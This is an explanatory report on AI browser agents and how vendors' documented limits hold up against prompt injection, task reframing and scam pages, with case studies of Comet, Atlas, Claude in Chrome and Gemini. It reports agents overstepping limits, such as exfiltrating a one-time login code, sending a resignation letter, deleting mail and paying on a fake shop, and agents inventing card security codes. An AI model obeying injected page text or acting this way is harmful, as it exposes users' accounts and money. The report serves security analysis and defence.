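# When product-level restrictions on AI agents fail in adversarial settings

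## Browser agents, their stated limits and the pages that mislead them

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers built around such an agent. Google added a Gemini-based agent to Chrome, and Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome as an extension. The companies that sell these agents also publish documented limits, which are statements that an agent will not do something, such as visit certain sites, or will do it only after asking, such as buy something.

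The stated limits of browser agents tend to sound alike, but very different mechanisms can implement them. The difference matters most in adversarial settings, where someone has written a web page to mislead the agent about what it is doing.

### From a request to a click

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and order a white T-shirt. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on Gemini, describes the process. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns a proposed action in a fixed format, such as a click at a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, with a short note of its purpose. A safety system may mark the proposal as allowed, allowed if the user confirms, or blocked. If the action may go ahead, the application converts the coordinates to pixels, performs the click, and sends the model a new screenshot.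 The cycle repeats until the shirt is ordered or the task stops.

The model proposes actions, and ordinary software carries them out on the shop's website, which leaves room for a check before each action runs. Nearly all of the model's information about the shop comes from the shop's own page, including what the buttons do and what the checkout supposedly requires.

A limit can be enforced at several points on this path, the earliest of which is the model. A model-level refusal is a limit that holds only because the vendor trained or instructed the model to decline. If the model reads the checkout page and proposes the forbidden action anyway, this kind of limit has no further check to block it.

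A classifier is a separate model that judges whether a page, an instruction or a proposed action is unsafe, and it can be wrong. It can screen the pages an agent reads or the actions it proposes. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan web content for likely attacks and a classifier that compares each proposed action with what the user asked for.

A permission system is the set of product rules that determine which sites the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when it must ask the user. A confirmation prompt pauses the agent so the user can approve one action before it happens. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists several approval modes, including one that skips all approvals, and also mentions websites where Claude needs approval for every action.

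The last kind of limit is a hard-coded gate, which is ordinary software that blocks an action whatever the model decides. In Chrome, for instance, the model has no direct access to the passwords that the browser stores, so even a persuasive page cannot get it to reveal any from that store.

Real products mix these. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes all four in a single browser. The mixture can be hard to see from outside because different mechanisms can produce similar prompts. Before the agent opens a banking site, software checks the address against a fixed list and Chrome asks the user. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, which depends on recognising that a purchase is about to happen. The user sees a question in both cases, but only the purchase prompt can fail to appear because a model misread the page.

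Outside testers run into the same difficulty. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) separate what an agent cannot do because of how the vendor built the product from what it will not do because of how the vendor trained the model. They ran experiments on seven products and could not always tell which kind of limit they were seeing. If only training holds an agent back, it may decline one crude test but still give way to a better one.

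### Why page text can act as a command

In indirect prompt injection, an agent reads text planted in content such as a web page or an email and treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing in which a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI responded to this and related findings with a newly trained model and stronger surrounding safeguards, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

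The weakness arises because a language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all enter that sequence and pass through the same layers of computation. Developers label the parts, which helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this labeling as good engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

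Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely eliminated. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers learned to set in advance which part of a query was the command, so the database engine could never execute the rest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for commands.

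Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. Take a piece of the model's internal representation and ask whether it came from a trusted source or an untrusted one. If both are equally common, the lowest error rate that any judge can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the best possible judge still errs once in a hundred cases. Only with no overlap at all does the error vanish.

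For raw tokens the overlap is obvious, since the word "send" gets the same numbers in a request as in a web page. But a model acts on later representations that take in the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it, so the theorem is less decisive than it first looks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lends the assumption some empirical support. It found that models identify who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

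Some experimental evidence also suggests that the single stream is part of the cause. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two models to take system instructions and user input through separate channels. On nearly every benchmark, attacks on these models succeeded less often than attacks on single-stream versions trained on the same data, even though the training included nothing about security. The models were small and experimental, however, and some attacks still succeeded.

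Agents still do not obey every instruction they read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. But vendors cannot guarantee that every injection will fail. Pant and colleagues' result rules out such a guarantee only for defences inside the shared stream, so it does not apply to a hard-coded policy engine outside the model.

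### Brave's disclosure about Comet

In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib, described the case that brought the problem to wide notice. Both work at Brave, a competitor that was developing its own browser agent and examining others for comparison. A user asked Comet only to summarise a Reddit page, but one comment on the page contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them. It went into the user's Perplexity and Gmail accounts, obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code, and passed both to the attacker, who could then take over the Perplexity account.

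Comet had so few restrictions in place here that it is hard to name one that failed. It passed page text to its model without distinguishing that text from the user's request, and it did not ask for confirmation before opening the mail or disclosing what it found.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and shipped a fix, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. In a test on August 13, the vulnerability appeared to be fixed. Brave published a week later, then added a note that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

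Chaikin and Sahib proposed that the browser keep the user's words separate from the page's, check each proposed action against the user's request, and ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. Their last proposal, which does not depend on a person or a model spotting the attack, was to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, since an agent asked to summarise a discussion does not need access to email.

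A single demonstration by a rival shows that something can happen, but not how often. Brave followed it with others, though. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later note on Sahib's own site, describes the weakness as industry-wide and credits OpenAI with adopting several of the recommendations in Atlas.

### Commands, reframed tasks and ordinary scams

The Comet attack used the plainest form of injected command, an instruction on the page to do something unrelated to the user's request. Summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require reading someone's mail, so a defender's check that compares the agent's action with the request has a fair chance of detecting the attack.

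In task reframing, the page content makes a forbidden action look like part of the user's task, or like something without real effects. Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that all six tools the security firm LayerX tested leaked data when a page presented the request as a game. OpenAI observes that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts, more than blunt attempts to override instructions. The company says that filters that sort inputs into malicious and harmless usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to recognise it. A model that has learned a documented limit, such as the rule against disclosing passwords, may still break it if the page describes the situation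 so that the rule does not seem to apply.

An ordinary scam page can mislead an agent without containing any instructions for the AI. A counterfeit shop like the one the security firm Guardio built for its tests is aimed at human shoppers, but an agent may buy from it too. An injection detector would find nothing on the page, and a check of the action against the user's request would pass because the user asked for a purchase. Agents therefore need scam detection as well as injection detection. Chrome runs its injection classifier in addition to the Safe Browsing scans that look for traditional scams. Besides scam detection, the remaining safeguard is a limit on the action itself, such as a rule that the user must complete every payment.

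These cases overlap in practice, since a reframed task usually involves some instruction. False information can also do damage later, because several agents carry what they read on one site into later conversations, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out. In their hypothetical example, an agent later gives a fake bank's phone number in answer to an innocent question. Their actual test of whether agents carry information over used harmless facts about a fictitious user.

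### The same-origin policy

Before browser agents, a malicious page in one tab could do little to the bank account in another, because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one site from reading or altering another site's content. Two pages share an origin only if their protocol, domain and port all match. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page therefore have different origins, as do a site's addresses with and without "www".

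The same-origin policy restricts scripts, the programs that pages run in the browser, but not users, who may choose to copy an account number from one tab into another. A browser agent moves information automatically, as a script does, but through the channels open to the user. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that whatever an agent reads on one site stays in its interaction history and can end up in a form on another. They tested five browsers with agents and six underlying models and found such unauthorised transfers throughout. Some happened without an attacker. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page into a text box may include material from a frame that belongs to a different site, giving the outer site data that the browser would have kept from it.

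In early 2026 Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude's Chrome extension and Comet all read frames from other origins, whereas Brave's Leo, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Firefox's AI mode did not. These three more restricted products could also do less for their users. The researchers demonstrated cross-origin data theft only on Atlas. For the other three products that read these frames, they showed that the preconditions existed but had no working injection. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication.

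That objection is partly right about what the researchers proved, but it concedes their main point. Where an agent can read and act across origins, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Browser software used to enforce that separation whatever a page contained, but now it depends partly on a model's judgement. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The potential harm depends on the deputy's authority, which for a browser agent can extend to every account the user has open. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents, so that software again decides which sites'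 data may be combined.

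## What vendors say their agents will not do

Few vendors consistently state, next to each documented limit, whether software or a model's judgement enforces it. Vendors' pages switch between "cannot", "is prohibited from" and "is designed to", and the limits change as vendors merge, discontinue and relaunch products under other names.

### The products and their documents

OpenAI has replaced its products fastest. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers Operator, a research preview released in January 2025 that worked in a remote browser. In July, OpenAI combined Operator with a research tool and a terminal to make ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its limits. Atlas followed in October, and *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives a short list of its limits.

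By June 2026 the Operator website had closed, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page that still listed agent mode as available to paying users. Atlas lasted less than ten months. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as Atlas's last day and pointed users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI describes two other products in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which covers an agent that again works on a remote computer, and *Codex Chrome extension*, which covers one that lets Codex, the company's coding agent, use a person's logged-in Chrome.

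Anthropic has revised the rules for its Chrome extension since opening it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, as described in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. It released the extension to all paying customers a year later, and the current limits are in its permissions guide and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Google's agent could first act on pages in late January 2026, about seven weeks after Parker described its limits.

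The table below lists the main limits in these documents. Help pages change without notice, so their dates refer to the versions quoted.

| Product and date | Documented limit | What the vendor says enforces it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Refuses banking transactions and stock trades | A policy that OpenAI encourages the model to follow | OpenAI |
| Operator, January 2025 | Does not open sites that could enable activities OpenAI prohibits | A restriction "at the system level" | OpenAI |
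| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Refuses account transfers, gambling and deals in regulated goods | Training | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Terminal fetches only images, certain datasets and related information | Network restrictions | OpenAI |
| Atlas, October 2025 | "cannot run code in the browser, download files, or install extensions" | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Codex extension, June 2026 | Asks before using each new website | Permission settings | OpenAI |
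| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Asks before payments, bookings and similar commitments | Not stated | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Model does not see the username and password a user enters to sign in | A separate form that sends them straight to the remote browser | OpenAI |
| Claude pilot, August 2025 | Does not use financial, adult or pirated-content sites | Blocked site categories | Anthropic |
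| Claude pilot, August 2025 | Asks before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data | Confirmation prompts, plus instructions to the model on sensitive actions | Anthropic |
| Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Makes no purchases or financial transactions, "regardless of permissions" | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude in Chrome, December 2026 | Asks before opening financial sites | Not stated | Anthropic |
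| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Asks before opening certain banking and medical sites | A fixed list in software | Parker |
| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Asks before signing in with a stored password | The password manager, which keeps stored passwords from the model | Parker |
| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages | A check that Parker groups with Chrome's safety classifiers | Parker |

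The table covers only vendors' promises, so it omits Comet and Copilot in Edge, for which the evidence comes from outside tests of their behaviour.

### Firm wording and soft limits

OpenAI's system cards are the most explicit of these documents, since they often separate training from system-level restrictions. Even so, their wording can make a limit sound firmer than it is. OpenAI wrote that it would "fully restrict" Operator from helping to buy or sell stocks, but in the next paragraph it described its policy on risky tasks as something it was encouraging the model to follow. On a set of synthetic test cases, OpenAI found that Operator refused 94 percent of high-risk tasks. The stock-trading ban was therefore a model-level refusal.

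At launch, OpenAI limited the network access of ChatGPT agent's terminal, switched off ChatGPT's memory and required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites. It said it might revisit each of these decisions.

OpenAI did not explain how it enforces what it says Atlas "cannot" do, although ordinary software can easily enforce the limits on its list. An agent with no download function can't download a file, whatever instructions a web page contains. But even if such a limit holds against every hostile page, the vendor may remove it in the next release. The desktop app that replaced Atlas supports downloads. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026), so does the upgraded Chrome extension, which can also read open tabs and fill in forms.

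On its cloud browser page, OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" for payments, which describes an intention, and then that it "will ask", which is a guarantee. OpenAI names no mechanism for either. The sign-in rule is easier to assess because OpenAI explains that the user's credentials go from a separate form to the remote browser without passing through the model. The page has no list of refused tasks, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the ban on account transfers still applies.

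The Codex extension gives the agent much more technical access than its documented behaviour uses. Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change data on every website and use the browser's debugging tools. Codex's own settings narrow this access. By default, Codex asks before using each new site, but the user can turn this prompt off, an option OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Codex asks for permission by host name, such as example.com, which is coarser than asking by origin because it ignores the protocol and port.

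In the April 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a task began when the user submitted it. By July, Google had added a step in which users review a plan and click a button to start. It also warned them that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with those sites. Approving the plan still leaves some of the most important decisions to the agent.

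### How Anthropic changed its limits

In August 2025, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites and required it to ask before making a purchase (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sixteen months later, one of these rules had become stricter and the other looser.

Anthropic loosened its rule on financial sites. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner described Anthropic's guidance as blocking banking sites entirely. By December 1, 2026, Anthropic was instead having Claude ask permission before opening a financial site, and its only examples of blocked sites were adult and pirated-content sites. But an Anthropic troubleshooting page still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories Claude blocks by default. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic updated one page and forgot the other, but a customer who reads both can't tell which is right.

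The written rule on purchases became stricter. The permissions guide from late August 2026 bans purchases regardless of the user's permission setting. Anthropic put several other actions on the same list, including creating accounts, handling card or identity data, executing trades and permanently deleting files or messages. By November, Anthropic had moved permanent deletion to a list of actions Claude may take with the user's explicit permission.

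A plausible reason for that last change is that people want help emptying an inbox. But Anthropic itself has warned about deletion. In a test before the 2025 pilot, a malicious email led Claude to delete a user's messages without asking. Anthropic reported that its new defences stopped that particular attack. Under the November rule, protection against a similar attack depends on Claude actually asking the user first.

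The current pages are also inconsistent about sensitive data. Anthropic states that Claude is prohibited from "inputting sensitive data", but elsewhere on the same page it lists entering sensitive information as an action that needs confirmation. The permissions guide matches the second version. Anthropic also states on the safety page that users remain responsible for purchases Claude makes for them, which may be ordinary legal caution but is odd if purchases are banned.

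Anthropic does not say whether code or instructions to the model enforce the prohibited list. In the permissions guide, Anthropic writes in one place that Claude "cannot" make purchases, in another that it "is prohibited from" making them, and in a third that some actions are "blocked regardless of mode". The safety page describes the product's protections, including training, classifiers, site blocklists and confirmation prompts, but does not link any of them to the prohibited list.

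Some details suggest that at least part of the list depends on the model. One prohibited action is completing instructions from emails or web content. Ordinary software cannot reliably recognise this, because instructions and data are inseparable, so someone or something has to judge where an instruction came from. In the mode that skips all approvals, according to the guide, "nothing checks its actions automatically". If that is literally true and the purchase ban still applies in that mode, the ban must rest on the model's training or instructions, but Anthropic may have a gate that it has not described. The 2025 pilot announcement more specifically mentions instructions that direct Claude on sensitive actions, but it is too old to settle how the 2026 list works.

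### Seven products under test

Outside tests can at least establish what agents do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran theirs in late January and early February 2026, on a Mac, with the latest stable version of each product. They built web pages on two domains and gave each page a different fact about which animals a fictitious woman named Alice likes. If only an embedded frame mentioned horses, for instance, and an agent's answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

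The researchers tested Atlas with and without its agent mode, and chose the setting that lets Claude act without asking. They counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once. When an agent did not do what they asked, they repeated the attempt at least three times in new conversations.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads text the user has typed | Reads masked passwords | Enters text when the user asks |
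|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Yes | No | With permission to switch modes |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes, after a January update |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
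| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The agents cannot be ranked simply from strict to lax. Copilot did not read frames, even from the same site, but it was the only agent that read several tabs from different sites without explicit permission. Comet read frames, but not tabs, from other sites. Every agent read pages as they appear to the logged-in user, including personalised content.

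Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome both read text from a password field, which the screen shows only as dots, so they must have used the page's underlying structure as well as its visible appearance. Gemini did not read the masked text in the test. This protection is separate from the one Parker describes, which covers passwords stored in the browser, not those a user has just typed into a page.

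Claude was also the only agent that ran new JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, at the researchers' request. It could do so both on the main page and inside frames from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this the most dangerous capability an agent might have, because it allows arbitrary code to run as part of a site. They link it to Claude's design as an extension with access to every domain, whereas browser makers built the other agents into their browsers. Atlas did not run code in the test, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it could not.

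In the basic test of page instructions, the user asked the agent to take whatever actions a page specified, and the page contained a harmless request to fill in two boxes. Atlas in agent mode complied. Claude, Comet and Gemini declined, which the researchers attribute to safeguards in the models. The remaining products did not fill in text for the user either, except for Atlas in ordinary mode, which asked permission to switch modes.

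Neither outcome proves much about real attacks. The user had told Atlas to follow the page, so its compliance was not clearly a mistake. The researchers presented the exercise as a measure of baseline responsiveness and did not try to develop sophisticated injections.

The researchers went further with Atlas, whose agent mode let a test page obtain content from an embedded frame that belonged to another site. A frame could also obtain content from the page around it. The second result is more worrying for ordinary browsing, because sites often show advertisements in frames on their own pages but rarely put private information in frames on other sites' pages. The researchers used only their own pages and a simplified injection, so no real user's data was at risk.

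All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end attack, which implies that an agent's access across sites becomes a reportable flaw only once somebody has also defeated the model's training. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The paper also lists Perplexity as not replying, but according to the University of Washington's later announcement, Perplexity declined the report.

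In that announcement, Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", and the paper recommends that users avoid them for now. Microsoft, which makes one of the products tested, funded part of the work through gifts. The results describe the products as they were in early 2026. Since then, Atlas has closed and Anthropic has added its classifier for proposed actions.

### Cannot and will not

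The study's distinction between what an agent cannot do and what it will not do also helps in reading a vendor's list. An item belongs in the first group only if the product never gives the model the information or tool it would need.

Firefox AI Mode has the clearest example of a restriction that the model cannot break. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, the browser writes a prompt that contains the text of the main page but nothing from embedded frames. The user can read this prompt in the chat window. The model cannot reveal what is in a frame, however persuasive the page is, because it never received the frame's contents.

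Copilot probably belongs in the same category, but the evidence is indirect. It consistently answered as if the test page had no frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner inferred that Microsoft does not pass frames to the model, though they could not check its input. Copilot also responded that it could not control elements on a site, but models can be wrong about their own tools.

The word "cannot" in an agent's reply is poor evidence that the agent is unable to do something. One agent that refused the page's instructions said that it "cannot follow instructions that are embedded in web content". The researchers attributed that refusal to the model's safeguards, which means the agent declined to follow the instructions even though it said it could not.

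In early trials, Atlas's ordinary mode sometimes included text from frames in its summaries, but it consistently left that text out in the main experiments. This inconsistency led the researchers to suspect a model safeguard, because the early summaries could not have contained the text if the product had never passed it to the model. An unannounced update might also explain the change.

Testers can prove that an agent is able to do something by getting it to do it once, but they can't prove that it is unable to, however many times it refuses. If an agent does something it is supposed to refuse on one attempt in five, independently each time, the chance that it refuses three times in a row is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. A tester who tries three times will therefore miss the weakness about half the time. An attacker has a better chance of finding it because he can try more often and change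 his approach after each failure.

An agent may refuse an action that it is able to take, as a demonstration with Claude shows. Researchers had Claude read a frame containing instructions to change the surrounding page, which belonged to a different site. Claude asked the user first and made the change when the user agreed. The researchers had chosen the setting that lets Claude act without asking, so the question probably came from the model and not from the product's permission rules. They did not have a working injection that would make Claude skip the question.

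Making an action impossible is not always better than training the model to refuse it. The University of Washington notes that Firefox AI Mode, the least risky product in the study, was also the most limited. An agent that never sees frames cannot help with a booking form inside one. A trained refusal can take account of context, and vendors can improve it without removing a feature. But a user who relies on one is trusting the model to recognise the situation, even when a page has been written to disguise it. A documented limit is informative only if the vendor states whether it is enforced by the product's design or depends on the model's judgement.

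Even when a vendor correctly says that its agent cannot do something, the statement applies only to one version of the product. Gemini could not enter text on pages in the researchers' early experiments, but it gained that ability when Google released an update in the middle of the study.

### What the documentation leaves out

The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT, gives a sense of how much an outsider can learn from published material. Its compilers answered a fixed set of questions about the product and linked to their evidence. They found documents on the agent's training against prompt injections, its use of a remote computer and the user's ability to stop it at any time.

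The entry gives little detail on other points. It describes the tasks that need approval only as "certain kinds of tasks", with checking out a shopping cart as the example. The compilers also note that the agent can sometimes proceed if it seeks feedback and the user does not respond. They marked compliance with existing standards as "unsure" and found no rules of web conduct specific to the agent. They also found no known incidents, though some may not have become public.

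The entry doesn't make clear whether memory was still turned off as a protection. One field describes access to past chats and stored memories, while another repeats OpenAI's statement that memory was off at launch. The first field may describe ChatGPT in general, or the setting may have changed later.

The AI Agent Index cites only internal datasets for prompt injection tests, and the one outside tester it names, SecureBio, worked on biological risks. OpenAI did bring in several cybersecurity organisations to look for injections, but did not name them. OpenAI says it withheld attack details and some mitigations to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap.

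That is a good reason to keep an attack private, but a weaker one for omitting what kind of mechanism enforces a limit. Parker named the mechanism for several of Chrome's limits. Attackers learn little from this that they couldn't find out with a few experiments, and users learn which limit is most likely to fail.

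## What happens to payment details

Many documented limits concern payments. Some protect the card number, and others protect the money. These risks are separate because an agent can give a card number to the wrong site without buying anything, or buy something without ever seeing the number.

### Where the number is and who enters it

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to paste the card number into the chat. The research firm Forrester writes that some early adopters do this, although an agent cannot yet complete a checkout with a consumer's payment data safely or within the rules. A pasted number becomes part of the model's input, and the agent can type it into any form it reaches.

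Browser autofill keeps the card number out of the chat because the browser stores the card and fills in the form itself. The model does not need the number, but it may still be able to read the completed form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found four products that could read text a user had typed into a page.

A shop may also have the card on file. An agent logged in to the user's account then only has to press a button to pay. AI companies can store cards too. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI-Powered Shopping Assistant That Can Research and Purchase* describes a service from November 2024 that let subscribers save their billing details with Perplexity and buy from selected merchants with one click.

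| Where the number is | How the shop gets paid | Does the model need the number? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the chat | The agent types the number | Yes | The agent types it into the wrong page |
| In browser autofill | The browser fills in the form | No | A fake shop receives the number |
| In a shop account | The shop charges the card on file | No | The agent places an unwanted order |
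| With the user | The user types the number | No | The user types it into a fake shop |
| With a payment company | The company gives the shop a substitute for the number | No | The substitute pays for the wrong thing |

The purchase follows much the same steps in each case. The agent picks a shop, fills a cart and opens the checkout. The payment details are entered, someone presses the final button, and the card's issuer approves or declines the charge.

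A limit can stop the purchase at any of these steps, but one that acts late may not protect the card number. A page's own code can read a form field as soon as the browser fills it, so a dishonest shop may already have the card details by the time a block on the final purchase button, like the one in Atlas, prevents the order.

### Comet on a real shop and a fake one

iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes Comet as refusing to fill in personal or payment information and refusing to complete purchases. iTnews gives no source for this description, so it is unclear whether Perplexity ever published the rule as a documented limit. TechSpot even lists making purchases among Comet's functions. But when iTnews tried some online shopping, Comet behaved as described. It put the requested goods in a cart and would not go through the checkout with payment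 details.

Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports a different result. Guardio, which sells scam protection to consumers, built a fake Walmart shop in 2025 and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Google Safe Browsing was active in Comet but did not block the shop.

In some runs, Comet ignored signs that the shop was not Walmart, used the browser's autofill to enter the saved address and card, and placed the order without asking the user. In others, it treated the site as suspicious and refused, or it stopped and asked the user to complete the checkout.

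The refusals and the handovers seem to come from two different safeguards. Comet refused when it suspected a scam, whereas the payment rule would require it to hand the checkout to the user on any shopping site, legitimate or not. In the runs where Comet paid, both safeguards failed.

Neither of them behaved like a hard-coded gate, which would have stopped the agent from submitting card details in every run. The payment rule was more likely a model-level refusal, although a classifier that sometimes failed to recognise a checkout page would produce the same pattern.

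Guardio's test shows that the limit was inconsistent, but not how often it failed. The researchers write that they ran the test "multiple times" but give no counts, which could mean two payments in five runs or two in fifty. Even if they had reported two payments in ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true payment rate would be about 3 to 56 percent.

They also did not report the same purchase on a genuine shop, so the test can't show whether the fake shop made Comet more likely to pay. The iTnews check can't show this either, because it used other pages and iTnews does not give a count either. The two results are compatible, since a few tries can easily miss a limit that applies only some of the time.

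Guardio also tested Comet on captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software. Comet was supposed to leave these to the user. Guardio used text invisible to human visitors to present one captcha as something the agent was allowed to handle, and Comet clicked a button that downloaded a harmless file. Guardio had not needed this kind of task reframing in the fake shop test.

iTnews asked Perplexity for comment but printed no reply, and Perplexity does not seem to have answered Guardio publicly. iTnews did quote Comet itself, which called the problems real and underappreciated. That tells us little, since a model has no special knowledge of its maker's position. In October 2025, Amazon (2025) cited press coverage of Guardio's work in a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, as evidence that Comet was vulnerable to scams.

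Perplexity added permission prompts to Comet. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced in a post quoted by LatestLY that Comet would ask for permission before "transacting on your behalf". TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* describes a prompt that appears before Comet clicks links or fills in forms, with the user's answer applying for the rest of the task. If a user on a fake shop approves form filling early on and no separate prompt appears for the payment, that approval already covers the card form.

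ecommerceguide, a directory that compiles public product information without testing anything, describes a later arrangement in which Comet fills in the payment fields and the user presses the buy button. If that is accurate, Perplexity has moved the limit from the form to the final click. This gives the user a clear chance to stop an unwanted order, but it protects the card number less well than the rule iTnews described.

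### Card details that agents made up

Comet gave away real card details in Guardio's test, and testers at hCaptcha found agents making up card details. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) covers the company's October 2025 tests of five agents on 20 kinds of abuse, such as opening multiple accounts and trying out card numbers. The agents attempted nearly everything the testers asked for.

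According to the testers' notes, Atlas, Comet and Google's Gemini Computer Use each entered a card number, then added an expiry date and a security code that the tester had not supplied. hCaptcha does not report whether any of these payments went through. They probably failed, because a guessed three-digit security code has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

An invented security code reveals nothing about the user, but the behaviour is still worrying. The code is supposed to show that the buyer has the card, so an agent that doesn't have the code ought to stop. These agents made one up instead. A user who gives an agent a card number but withholds the code therefore cannot count on the agent to ask for it.

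In these tests, the testers themselves asked for the abuse, and no web page misled the agents. Wolffarth (2025), who manages hCaptcha's enterprise business, writes in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't* that hCaptcha examined how agents behave "when asked to do malicious things". The results are evidence of what agents will do for a dishonest user, but only indirect evidence of how well they protect an honest user from a deceptive page.

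Unlike Guardio, hCaptcha published counts, but they cover all the scenarios together. Atlas completed 16 of 19 applicable cases, and Comet completed 15 of 18 and refused two. The categories are also hard to interpret. Claude's row lists all 18 of its cases as completed, but also lists three in which only a missing feature stopped it. hCaptcha mentions no invented card details for Claude or for Manus, the fifth agent, but it published only selected notes, so this doesn't show that either agent declined to invent them.

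hCaptcha has a commercial interest in the subject. hCaptcha's own website lists the report alongside products that detect bots and AI agents, and the report closes by recommending one of them. That is a reason for caution about its broadest conclusion, that all the agents are "equally irresponsible". The notes on card details are more specific, and other testers could check them. One of the report's recommendations is that agents should never make up expiry dates or security codes.

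### Handing the keyboard to the user

Vendors can avoid some of these problems by keeping the agent away from the card number. In OpenAI's takeover mode, the agent gives the user control of the browser, the user types the card number, and the agent then resumes. The user never has to put the number in the chat and can look at the page before typing.

A card number that the user types during a takeover stays hidden from the model only if the product stops capturing the page while the user is in control and the number is no longer readable when the agent resumes. Atlas in agent mode, for example, could read even a masked password. OpenAI's later cloud browser avoids this problem for login details by using a separate sign-in form.

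The agent also has to hand control to the user, or at least ask, at the right moment. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before completing a purchase and measured a confirmation recall of 100 percent for financial transactions. The agent also passed all eight of OpenAI's tests on tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake. But OpenAI lists these tests under mistakes by the agent, separately from its tests of prompt injection. The tests for mistakes do not show whether the agent would still ask on a page designed to make asking seem unnecessary.

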